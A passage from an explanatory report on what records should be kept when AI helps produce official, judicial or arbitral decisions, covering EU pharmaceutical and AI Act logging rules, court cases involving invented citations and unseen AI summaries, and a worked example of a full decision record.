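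Clause 10.2 calls for effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to the model. The draft names no method, but a hash of the approved model file, stored outside the operators' control, would be enough. The clause does not cover the log of what the model did.

Under clause 10.5, a firm must keep records of human review if a model feeds into a person's decision and the firm has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. Under clause 3.3, the firm should also monitor the reviewer's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Bhandari calls this a trade in which the firm tests the model less but documents and monitors the reviewer, and considers the second part harder because most teams have more practice at testing software. The draft doesn't specify what the review record must contain. On a lenient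 reading, a column of 500 ticks might satisfy the clause, though an inspector could learn very little from it about whether anyone had looked at the outputs.

### Language models and the reopened question

The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. It covers only models that are both static, meaning they do not change while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. This makes last year's test results weaker evidence, for an inspector, of how the model behaves in the factory today.

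Randomness can't be the whole reason, because drug makers already control variable things, including tests on living cells and their own staff, as *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out. Drapeau thinks language models fit the draft badly for other reasons. A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer is also model output and may not describe how the answer arose. A high probability for the next word doesn't mean the sentence is true. And a supplier may alter a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing, which defeats change control.

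A manufacturer could partly solve the last of these problems by running a downloadable model on its own servers, freezing it, and setting it to always choose the most probable word. This would remove much of the variation and all of the supplier's unannounced updates, but it would not solve the training-data problem. The draft also excludes language models by name and makes no exception for such a set-up.

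The EMA has since reopened the question of whether to allow generative AI. Responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing it, according to the EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*. The agency held an open session with experts on 30 June 2026, and its drafting group reviewed their contributions in private the next day. It asked the experts how well guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) prevent fabricated data, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to generative AI regardless of safeguards. It also asked whether Annex 22 needs its own wording on tampering or Annex 11 already covers it, and how manufacturers can preserve independent audits when a cloud supplier runs the system.

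If the EMA relaxes the exclusion, Drapeau expects the burden to fall on the human reviewer. Drapeau proposes that a firm qualify a named person to review one version of a particular system for one defined task. The evidence would come from tests, such as whether the reviewer spots a fabricated reference under realistic time pressure. An inspector could check the records of those tests, but would learn little about the reviewer's ability to do that task from a general AI course certificate.

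The EMA's inspectors planned to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online reported that the draft had attracted about 1,300 comments and was still not final on 4 November 2026. The exclusion therefore remains the regulators' published position, although the wording may change.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends logging duties to many other sectors, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. It also lists systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or that are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A research tool built for arbitrators might therefore count as high-risk, although the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as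 medical devices and lifts, but it does not list medicines law, so most AI in drug factories will probably fall outside these duties.

The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*), though many web pages still give August 2026 as the starting date. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists late technical standards among the reasons for its changes.

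Three articles divide the work between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

- **Article 12** requires that the system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep those logs, to the extent that it controls them. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.
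- **Article 26(6)**, which activeMind.legal also reproduces, gives the deployer the same duty for the logs that it controls.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For a benefits score, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to contain the claimant's data, the score, or what the official did after seeing it.

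The words about control leave another gap, because if a cloud company holds the logs, the provider and the deployer may each tell an inspector that the logs are outside their control. Their contracts would have to specify who keeps which logs, so an inspector should ask for the contracts first.

Six months is also short for anyone who expects a challenge. A log kept only for that minimum could have been deleted two months before the Quebec court annulled the arbitrator's award. A longer period may be "appropriate" for a system used in disputes, but the Act leaves the provider and deployer to judge that. By comparison, American drug makers generally have to keep a batch's production records for at least a year after the batch expires.

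None of the three articles requires logs to show whether anyone has tampered with them. Elsewhere the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but a hostile reviewer will suspect the organisation that owns the log. An authority can ask a provider for access to the logs, and the provider could comply fully by handing over a file that its own staff were free to edit.

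### Two unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards should supply some of the missing detail, though neither was final in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they fit together. ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log an AI system. prEN 18229-1, from the European standards body CEN, builds on it and maps the requirements to the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the European standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

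The international standard had reached its final draft by June, and the German standards body plans to base its version on a 2026 edition, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. On 28 May 2026, the European standard entered its enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on the text. CEN plans to publish its *AI trustworthiness framework* on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

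The international draft lists events to log, including software errors, user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs, signs of attack or bias, and human interventions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, adds that entries must include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The provider must also document why it chose to log some events and not others, and what happens if the log's memory fills up. An inspector could use that document to tell a deliberate omission from a fault.

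Standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to a vote that winter, lists checking the log for tampering among the things that logging "can include", and even timestamps are only recommended. The organisation "shall" identify its requirements for protecting the log's integrity, so the body under inspection is the first to judge how much protection the log needs.

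The European draft is stricter in at least one respect. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also counts it as an event when an expected change fails to occur, so a system could log that a scheduled human check never took place. It has a clause on protecting logs too, though national bodies could still change that clause after the enquiry.

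Article 12 of the European draft defines traceability in terms of the product. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A recruitment system could pass that test when it ranked an applicant last, yet its log might not show whether the manager who rejected the applicant had read the application.

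## Appeals and judicial review

A judge conducting appellate review usually has to work from the file and the stated reasons. Unlike an inspector, the judge can rarely ask staff about a gap in the log.

### The record, the reasons and deference

Lawyers call the material from the earlier stage the "record below". It normally includes the application, the evidence, any submissions and the decision. In the United States, the agency that made the decision also compiles and certifies the record, and courts presume it did so properly unless the challenger has good evidence that it didn't. A challenger who suspects that AI played a part therefore has to start from the record the agency compiled.

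The standard of review determines how closely a judge examines a decision. It sets the court's deference, which is its willingness to leave a decision alone even if the judge might have decided differently. American courts generally ask whether an agency acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence. Canadian courts usually ask whether a decision was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, they begin with the decision-maker's reasons and cannot replace bad reasons with better ones of their own.

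In England, a court can find a decision unlawful because no reasonable official could have reached it, or because the official reached it unreasonably, for instance by ignoring something relevant. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, adds that judges scrutinise a decision more closely when its consequences for the person are grave.

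Some appeals are much fuller than this. If the Home Office (the British interior ministry) refuses an asylum claim, the claimant can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears evidence and considers the claim afresh. Further appeals, to the Upper Tribunal and then the Court of Appeal, are mainly about errors of law.

A deferential court that tests a decision by its reasons will tend to uphold one whose reasons are clear and complete, but a language model can write such reasons for almost any result. Administrative Law Matters says a chatbot may help an official explain a decision better, but warns that a lazy official will let the chatbot decide. The written reasons could look much the same in both cases.

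### Why courts distrust late reasons

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the leading American case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had refused to let a utility company's managers convert their preferred stock on the same terms as other holders, because they had bought it while reorganising the company. The SEC thought the courts' own rules about company managers required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers also defended the refusal by citing the commission's long experience of reorganisations. The Court would not consider that ground because the commission had not relied on it when it acted.

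The SEC then reconsidered, reached the same result, gave its experience as the reason, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The first order had failed, even though its result was defensible, because Congress had given the choice to the commission and a lawyer's argument could not replace a judgement that the commission had never made.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a decision made without stated reasons. The Secretary of Transportation had approved money for a motorway through a park in Memphis, although the law forbade this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. When campaigners sued, the government filed affidavits explaining the choice. The Supreme Court treated these as after-the-fact reasons and sent the case back for review on the full record the Secretary had before him when he decided. It added that the trial judge could question the officials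 if necessary, since there were no findings. Where an agency has made formal findings, however, a court will not inquire into officials' thinking unless the challenger has strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

English courts are a little more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the council had told a family from Greece that they were intentionally homeless because it did not accept that relatives had harassed them there. After the family sued, a council officer swore that the real reason was that they could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council rely on this and quashed the decision. It held that officials may use later evidence to clarify their reasons, but generally not to change them fundamentally. In *Nash* (2001), the High Court told judges to consider, among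 other things, whether there was a real risk that someone had composed the new reasons to support the decision.

An official who writes reasons after a challenge knows which points the challenger has attacked. Even an honest official may describe a more careful process than the one that took place, because people tend to remember events as tidier than they were. Language models make the problem worse because anyone can now use one to produce a polished justification, with references to the file, in a minute.

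### An AI log outside the record

*Chenery* does not bar a log entry that software wrote during the decision, because the entry is not an after-the-fact reason. The entry may still fall outside the record. Suppose an American official saw a risk score of 7 but never opened the log on the supplier's server, which held the model version, the inputs and the confidence value. The agency can say that the log was not before the official and leave it out of the certified record.

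The agency might also leave the AI's drafts and summaries out of the record on the ground that they are part of its internal deliberations. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that privileged deliberative documents do not belong in the record. But if the agency later wants to use the same log to prove that the official spent an hour on the file, the challenger will object that the court can't look beyond the record.

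In English judicial review, the public body owes the court a duty of candour about how it made the decision, so the log is more likely to be disclosed. But someone usually has to explain the log. If a witness says that a five-second entry recorded only the end of a long review, that is the kind of late evidence that judges should treat with caution under *Ermakov*.

The safest course is to save in the official file, at the time of the decision, the AI output that the official read, and to state in the reasons how the official assessed it. If the agency produces a log two years later, the log can then confirm an account already in the record.

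### Software that only organises the file

Canada's immigration department has faced a good deal of litigation over Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that came up in the Quebec case. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI or decision-making algorithm. The tool lets officers see many applications in one place and offers standard wording for their notes.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that the refusal was unfair because Chinook had produced it. The Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge was willing to accept that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that the court had to decide whether the decision was fair and reasonable on the record, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

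This is sensible where the applicant has only suspicion. An applicant can win against bad reasons without mentioning the software, and it seems odd to quash a well-reasoned decision because of the software that displayed the file. But the reasons are a poor test of what the officer saw. In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), a study permit case, the government filed an official's affidavit on how Chinook works. Officers paste their notes into the department's main system, and the working spreadsheet is not kept. The court therefore had the department's own sworn account of how the tool works in general, but no copy of what the officer saw on screen when reading that application.

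A tool that only organises files can still affect a result, for example by leaving out a column or suggesting a stock phrase for refusal. An applicant would need the missing spreadsheet to show this. The Quebec court that annulled the arbitral award distinguished the Chinook cases on their evidence, but that evidence came largely from the government.

Courts may be more willing to intervene when the software's output is plainly wrong. *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says* (McNicol, 2026) reports on a New Zealand case in which a justice ministry system had generated inaccurate criminal histories. One lawyer sees the Court of Appeal's ruling as a sign that people can challenge AI-driven government decisions in court.

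### Two sources that did not exist

In two 2026 cases, judges discovered that an official had relied on a source nobody could find. Neither judge had a log showing how the false reference came about.

The British case involved a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child. She said she had suffered a forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse, and that her husband would kill her if she returned. The Home Office's refusal letter cited a July 2021 Country Policy and Information Note on Morocco as evidence that the state could protect her. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, an Upper Tribunal judge could find no such note in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it had ever existed.

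The Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use* explains that these notes are meant for outsiders as well as staff, which makes them easy to check. The judge could therefore establish with some confidence that the cited note did not exist, but he could only infer that AI had been used. He wrote that the references "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and that if AI had invented them it was an extremely serious failing. The Home Office's spokesperson did not directly address the point.

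An official may have mislabelled a Country Information Note, an unpublished internal document with a similar name that the Home Office later produced. That could explain the wrong title but not the official's conclusion, because the note did not treat the country as broadly safe for women fleeing abusive husbands or forced marriages. It recorded widespread child marriage and the lack of an explicit law against marital rape.

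The judge criticised the decision without settling the matter. He compared relying on a nonexistent document to relying on "bogus evidence", and called it a serious procedural irregularity whatever its origin. The woman's appeal was still before the tribunal in late July.

The court drew no inference about AI in the Canadian case, *Horvath v. Canada*. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes the Federal Court's ruling of 3 November. A Hungarian man had held refugee status in Canada since 2016. In 2024 a division of the Immigration and Refugee Board took it away because a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said he had not known of the Hungarian case and that the police force he used to work for had invented the charges.

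The board's power to act depended on whether harassment was a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. The adjudicator quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was. The adjudicator named no case, and Justice Angus Grant found that the quotation appeared nowhere in the court's rulings. The invented quotation on this pivotal question, together with other errors, led him to send the case back. He would have overlooked a forgotten citation or a fair paraphrase of real authority.

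Justice Grant said it was "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about. Nobody had raised AI in the case. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that the adjudicator used it and thinks they more likely misread some of the extensive case law the government had supplied. The board says it directs members not to use AI in their adjudicative work, but a hostile reader will want evidence of what this member did.

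Ivanyi's theory also points to a source of error that a log of the adjudicator's own AI use would miss. Administrative Law Matters notes that Canadian decision-makers may copy from the parties' submissions, which may contain material invented by AI. A record that labeled each passage with its source document would reveal the copying, whether or not the adjudicator used AI.

The missing log mattered less to the people affected than one might expect, because the judges could look for the sources themselves. It is much harder to notice when a summary leaves out a fact.

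### The Home Office's unseen summaries

The Home Office uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Asylum Policy Search, a chat-style tool that answers officials' questions about conditions in other countries, went to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages. Its rollout began in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* appeared in October 2026, after six months of parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but most of the report's important facts come from ministers and Home Office documents.

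The Home Office does not tell claimants when an official has used either tool on their case. It has defended this by saying that the summary is only an extra aid and that the official must still review the full transcript. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer by the minister then responsible, said more broadly that claimants receive no details of the process or tools used, and that AI had not changed this.

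A claimant or lawyer can get the transcript and audio recording of the interview but can't see the AI's summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the interview record itself. Alsherif and Deen (2026) write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that officials have no duty to check the AI's output against the source.

Norris told Parliament that all questions put to "the tool", apparently Asylum Policy Search, are logged and auditable, but he gave no such assurance about keeping the summaries. A list of questions without the answers would be of limited use to a judge and would contain nothing about the interview.

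Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Open Rights Group estimates that this was about 0.3% of the total, assuming the Home Office processed some 70,000 cases in those months. The specialists passed 139 and failed 45 (22%), leaving 19 with neither result. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of the 56 summaries that went to a second review also failed. Every first-round failure is supposed to go to that review, so the second reviewers must have reversed or not yet reached at least 15 of the 45.

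Open Rights Group compares these figures with the 9% of summaries that the Home Office removed from its earlier pilot for inaccuracy or missing information. The comparison is loose because the tests may have differed. The sample is also small, so even if the specialists picked it at random, the true failure rate could be from about 17% to 28%.

The marking scheme is more worrying than the headline number because a summary could pass while omitting the fact the claim depends on. A summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting oriented in the case or score it two or below for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

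Asylum Policy Search has no ongoing quality check. In April Norris said specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped. The Home Office plans no independent audit of either tool.

The Home Office's main answer is that the tools don't decide anything. In a companion answer, Norris said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Yet the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, which covers the 2024 pilots, found that officials with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Illingworth concludes that the summary saves time to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That may overstate the effect, because people also read faster when they know what is coming. But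 a hostile reviewer could easily argue from the time saved that officials relied on the summary in place of the transcript, and an official's signature on the decision doesn't show otherwise.

### What an appeal judge could see

Suppose a claimant said on page 31 of her transcript that the police had detained her a second time. The summary leaves this out, and the refusal letter discusses only the first detention.

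On a full appeal the tribunal has the transcript, so the appellant's lawyer can point to page 31 and the judge can weigh the whole account afresh. The appeal may well correct the result, but neither the judge nor the lawyer will learn that a summary caused the mistake, so nobody will look for the same omission in other files.

On judicial review, the judge could see that the official had failed to deal with a relevant fact, and might quash the decision for that reason. English law also allows a challenge where a material mistake of fact has caused unfairness. But the judge could not tell whether the official had read page 31 and thought it unimportant, or had never reached it. The summary would be good evidence on this, especially if the letter followed the summary's order and wording. At least in the pilot, the summary did not cite the transcript, so the official had no quick way to spot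 the gap. The legal opinion for Open Rights Group recommends an audit trail of each step in the decision to show that the official did not discard the source material.

For a decision that may have involved the policy-search tool, a judge could compare the refusal letter with the published country notes, as the judge in the Moroccan case tried to do. The tool's log of questions might then show whether the official had asked it about Morocco. An empty log would rule out the approved tool, but not a chatbot on the official's own phone.

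A claimant who doesn't know about the AI may also raise the point too late. In *Home Secretary v CP*, a Court of Appeal case from July 2026, the Home Office complained that the Upper Tribunal had failed to consider whether a man could live safely elsewhere in Jamaica. Solicitors Journal's *Home Secretary v CP* reports that the complaint failed, and that the Home Office's representative had declined an invitation to say more about it. A court might be more lenient with a claimant whom the government hadn't told about the AI, but she would first have to learn that it was used. Open Rights Group has struggled to find this out even with the help of two MPs, and the Information Commissioner let the Home Office withhold information about the pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

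### A judge who explained his use of AI

Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal's tax chamber used AI when ruling on an application for documents from the tax authority in *VP Evans v HMRC* [2025] UKFTT 1112 (TC). According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on the judiciary's private system, mainly to summarise the papers. He said he treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He wrote that the judgement applied had been "entirely mine".

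He also explained that the case suited the tool because it raised a procedural question, he decided it without a hearing, both sides argued in writing, and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. This makes his statement more useful to an appeal court than a bare assurance, because either party could compare the decision with its own submissions and object if he had missed an argument.

The statement is still only an attestation, because he did not publish the summaries or the prompts and an appeal judge would have to take his word for the checking. But he gave his account in the decision itself, before anyone challenged it, so *Ermakov* would not be a problem. The losing party could appeal on the basis of what he disclosed, an opportunity that Home Office claimants do not have.

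Judge McNall noted that judges are not generally obliged to describe their research or preparatory work. The main argument for requiring them to disclose AI use is fairness, because a party can't correct a bad AI summary without knowing that it exists. The legal opinion for Open Rights Group predicts litigation over whether people affected by official decisions have a right to know that AI was used, and how, including the prompts. It would be hard to justify requiring this disclosure from a junior official but not from the judge who hears the appeal. A routine duty to disclose would also mean that courts didn't have to guess from "hallmarks" in the prose whether AI was used.

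Law clerks and AI models can both get a summary wrong, but a court knows its clerks and can hold them to account. A supplier may change its model between one case and the next. That is a reason to record a model's help, despite the objection that nobody expects a judgment to list what a clerk summarised and that an appeal court can judge the reasons on their merits, as in *Haghshenas*.

Deliberative secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Judges must be free to try out an argument and abandon it, and a prompt such as "give me the best case for the claimant" might look like bias to the side that lost. If losing parties could demand prompts in every case, many would. Administrative Law Matters suggests that invented sources or other signs of generative AI may justify lifting the secrecy and asking the decision-maker for an explanation, including the prompts. This threshold protects ordinary deliberation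 but works badly for omissions, which leave no such signs.

A general duty to disclose might also produce useless statements. If judges had to disclose every spelling correction and database search, most would adopt a standard sentence, and readers would learn to skip it. Judges who thought disclosure would cause them trouble might use the tools without disclosing it.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Judges would have to disclose when AI had summarised evidence or submissions they were deciding on, or had drafted part of the reasons, and say what they had checked. The court would keep the summaries and prompts under seal in case an appeal judge needed them. The legal opinion's example suggests where the limits of this duty might be. It accepts that a busy judge might usefully have AI condense years of correspondence before a procedural hearing, because the lawyers will be there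 to correct any misunderstanding. Where there is no hearing, as in *VP Evans*, the parties can correct a misunderstanding only if the judge shows them the summary before deciding.

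## What the record must contain

The three kinds of review differ in who starts them, what the reviewer can see and which faults are fatal.

| | Enforcement review | Regulatory inspection | Appellate review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The loser applies to annul the award, or the winner applies to enforce it | The authority decides to inspect, routinely or after a complaint | Someone affected by the decision appeals or seeks judicial review |
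| What the reviewer can compel | Little; drafts and deliberations normally stay secret | Records, and access to the site and its staff | Usually the record below; more where the law requires disclosure |
| What the reviewer sees by default | The award, the arbitration agreement and the procedural file | Whichever files the inspector picks | The earlier evidence and submissions, and the reasons |
| Fatal defect | A fault on a closed list, such as someone other than the arbitrator deciding | The absence of a record or check that the rules require, even if the result was right | Reasons that don't support the result, an error of law or an unfair procedure |
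| Usual distance in time | Months for annulment, sometimes years for enforcement abroad | Anything from the same day to the end of the period for keeping records | Months, and often more than a year |

A fault that invalidates a decision in one kind of review may not do so in another. When the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award with the invented authorities, it noted that a decision with the same breach might be upheld on appeal if it contained no error, or on judicial review if it was reasonable.

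These differences determine what the record must contain. An arbitrator must keep drafts so that they can offer them to the court. The Quebec claimants applied almost three months after the award, so an arbitrator who deletes session logs on the day of the award does so before knowing whether anyone will challenge it. For an inspection, completeness matters more. An appeal judge compares the reasons with the material the official had, so the record must capture both at the time of the decision.

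### A refused licence

Suppose a scrapyard owner applies to a council for a licence. The 240-page file includes fire service reports, a noise survey and letters from neighbours. On the morning of 14 May, a licensing officer gives the file to a language model and asks for a two-page summary. In the afternoon, the officer asks the model to draft reasons, edits them and refuses the licence.

The model's draft relied on two fire-safety notices, noise at night and an earlier appeal decision. But the fire service had withdrawn one of the notices in a letter at page 187, and the appeal decision did not exist. The officer caught both mistakes but relied on the summary of the noise survey's 36-page appendix instead of reading it. The owner appeals in July, and a judge hears the case the following February.

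A full record of this decision has twelve fields. A field is rated "needed" if the reviewer would struggle to settle the question without it. The ratings follow from what each reviewer can see and reject, and no statute sets them.

| Field | The reviewer's question | Enforcement | Inspection | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker and authority | Who decided, and what gave them the power? | Needed | Needed | Needed |
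| Task given to the AI | What did they ask it to do? | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| System and version | Which system produced this output? | Rarely matters | Needed | Helps |
| Instructions and settings | What could have steered the output? | Helps | Needed | Helps |
| Source material, with hashes | What did the AI and the person have in front of them? | Rarely matters | Needed | Needed |
| Retrieved documents and tool calls | Did the AI bring in anything from outside the file? | Needed | Needed | Needed |
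| Full output, with discarded drafts | What did the AI contribute? | Helps | Needed | Helps |
| Checks on cited sources | Does each source exist and support the point? | Needed | Needed | Helps |
| Human changes | What did the person do with the output? | Needed | Needed | Helps |
| Final reasons | Why this result? | Helps | Helps | Needed |
| Times | Did things happen in the order claimed? | Needed | Needed | Needed |
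| Known gaps | What is missing, and why? | Rarely matters | Needed | Helps |

### The person, the task and the system

The record should name the officer, the officer's post and the rule that allows that post to refuse licences. A department's name is not enough. Brandes, when grading public records from online platforms, accepted the platform's name as a complete answer to who decided, but a hostile lawyer can't ask a company whether it read page 187. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), a design for recording how people review AI-generated descriptions of data, recommends that software require a named reviewer. An arbitrator should also record any consent the parties gave to the use of AI, though this consent matters only in enforcement review.

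The task given to the model needs careful wording because it can show who chose the result. If the officer typed "draft a refusal" before opening the file, the owner's lawyer will say the officer had already decided. If the officer typed "draft a decision", the model chose the outcome. In the scrapyard case, the officer avoided both problems by reading the summary and parts of the file, noting a provisional view against the licence at 13:10, and only then asking for draft reasons.

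The record needs the exact version of the system as well as its product name, because suppliers update their models. *Documentation*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests that organisations document how they will track each update, so that they can explain why one version's output might differ from another's. The version matters most to inspectors. If the recorded version tends to omit withdrawal letters from its summaries, an inspector can use the record to find other refusals that version helped to write. An appeal judge who already has the letter rarely needs to know the version.

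The instructions include whatever the officer typed and any standing instructions that the council's software adds without the officer seeing them. A standing limit of two pages per summary might explain why the model left out the letter. This part of the record also includes the settings that control the randomness and length of the output. These settings matter mainly to inspectors and for replay (running the recorded inputs through the recorded system again).

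### Sources, outputs and checks

The record should list every document in the file with its hash. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that can store a confidential document's hash in place of the document. The hash identifies the exact version that informed a decision, but only while someone keeps a copy to compare with it. It also doesn't show that the model could read the document. In the scrapyard case, the software couldn't extract any text from nine handwritten letters, so the record also needs to list the pages that the model received as text.

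*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI systems that coordinate patient care, goes further and records each piece of evidence with its source, its strength and whether it applies. A list like that would have put the fire notice and the letter withdrawing it on adjacent lines.

Many AI tools also search for more material while they work. Here the model searched a council database and retrieved the noise policy and three earlier refusals, which the owner had never seen. An appeal judge may find it unfair to rely on these documents if the owner had no chance to respond, and a party to an arbitration could make the same complaint about an award. The record should contain the passages as the model received them, since the database may have changed by the time of the hearing. If an AI agent planned its own steps, the record should also contain each tool it used and what came back, the plans it rejected,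 and any work it passed to another agent.

The record must include every draft, even the discarded ones. The officer had the AI draft the reasons three times. If the record holds only the third version, the owner's lawyer will suggest that the first recommended granting the licence, and the council won't be able to disprove it. An arbitrator may want to keep discarded drafts sealed, but must still save them to be able to produce them later.

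The record should also mark which outputs the officer saw, because software may generate text it never displays. The trade publication TechTarget contrasts an ordinary audit trail, which shows that someone approved something, with a "decision trail", which also shows what that person saw and what they accepted or questioned.

Each cited source needs one check that it exists and another that it supports the point. For each source, the officer lists where and when they opened it and the passage relied on. For the invented appeal decision, the entry reads "not in the tribunal's register; deleted".

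Software can compare the draft with the final text and show that "two notices" became "one notice", but the officer has to explain why ("second notice withdrawn, p. 187"). *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* would require a reason for every human edit. That seems excessive for spelling corrections, and officials who had to explain every punctuation change would soon paste in the same phrase each time.

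An official who agrees with the model also needs to record why. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a logging format with six groups of fields, one of which covers human overrides. An official who accepts the model's draft overrides nothing, so those fields would give little evidence of whether the official thought about the draft.

### Reasons, times and gaps

The record should contain the final reasons exactly as the council sent them. Brandes cites a useful minimum from Australian law. Where a statute requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence behind those findings. An enforcement court won't review the quality of the reasons, but it may still require that they exist. The Quebec Superior Court noted that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld the annulment of an award that contained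 no reasons.

Brandes starts from four things a reader may want to do with a record: explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. The reasons for the refusal should therefore include its limits, for example that it is not a finding that the owner committed an offence, and where and on what grounds the owner can challenge it.

Each entry needs the time of the event and the time someone recorded it. Brandes wrote a check that flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, though users can change that limit. The check catches careless delay but not fraud, because anyone who writes a record late can also type in an earlier time.

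The last field is for known gaps. One of the platform records Brandes examined includes a note that the deciding team did not know the content's date, and that someone had entered the decision date instead so that the form would upload. The note keeps the false date from misleading anyone. In the scrapyard case, the officer writes that nobody at the council read the noise appendix (pages 96 to 131) and that the officer read the nine handwritten letters on paper.

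That entry gives the owner's lawyer something to attack. But the lawyer might have found the gap anyway from the times the officer opened each part of the file, and the council's silence would then have looked deliberate.

### Five questions for a thin record and a full one

A council using ordinary office software might have kept only the 240-page file, the signed refusal letter, and a log line showing that the officer's account generated a summary at 10:42 and marked it "approved". The owner's lawyer could ask the council the same five questions in either case.

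| Hostile question | With the thin record | With the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officer decide, or did the model? | A signature and the word "approved" | A provisional view, noted at 13:10, before the model drafted any reasons |
| Who noticed the letter at page 187? | The refusal relies on only one notice, but either the officer or the model could have noticed the withdrawal | The model's draft relied on two notices; the officer changed this to one and cited page 187 |
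| What else did the model get wrong? | No draft survives, so nobody can tell | It invented an appeal decision, which the officer looked for and deleted |
| Did the officer read all the noise evidence? | The letter cites the survey, so a reader might assume so | No; the officer relied on the summary for the appendix |
| Did you write this after the appeal arrived? | The log line has a time, but council staff could have edited it | The record matches a hash that the council lodged with an outside body on 14 May |

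*Brain API* reports a similar gap between its fuller record and an ordinary log. Its developers could also recompute the system's choice from the fuller record alone in all ten decisions. But their software simply picked the highest-ranked option that complied with policy. Nobody can recompute a licence refusal this way, because the officer had to judge how much one fire notice should count.

The answer about the noise evidence hurts the council. With the thin record, a deferential judge might have assumed that the officer read everything and upheld the refusal. With the full record, the owner can ask the judge to send the noise question back. A council that expects only appeals therefore has some incentive to record less. That incentive is weaker where an inspector might treat the missing record as a violation, or where the court expects officials to be candid about how they decided. The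 full record also helps limit the damage, because the judge can see that the officer checked the fire-safety ground against the file.

Brandes illustrates the same benefit with an invented record. In it, an automated system flags a change to a clinical trial as significant under a rule that covers only changes made after enrolment began. The change came earlier, so the decision is wrong. The record is truthful and passes every automatic check, but a reader can find the mistake by comparing two dates.

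### Published schemes

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found more than 25 published formats for recording automated decisions, but none covered all four infrastructure layers it considered.

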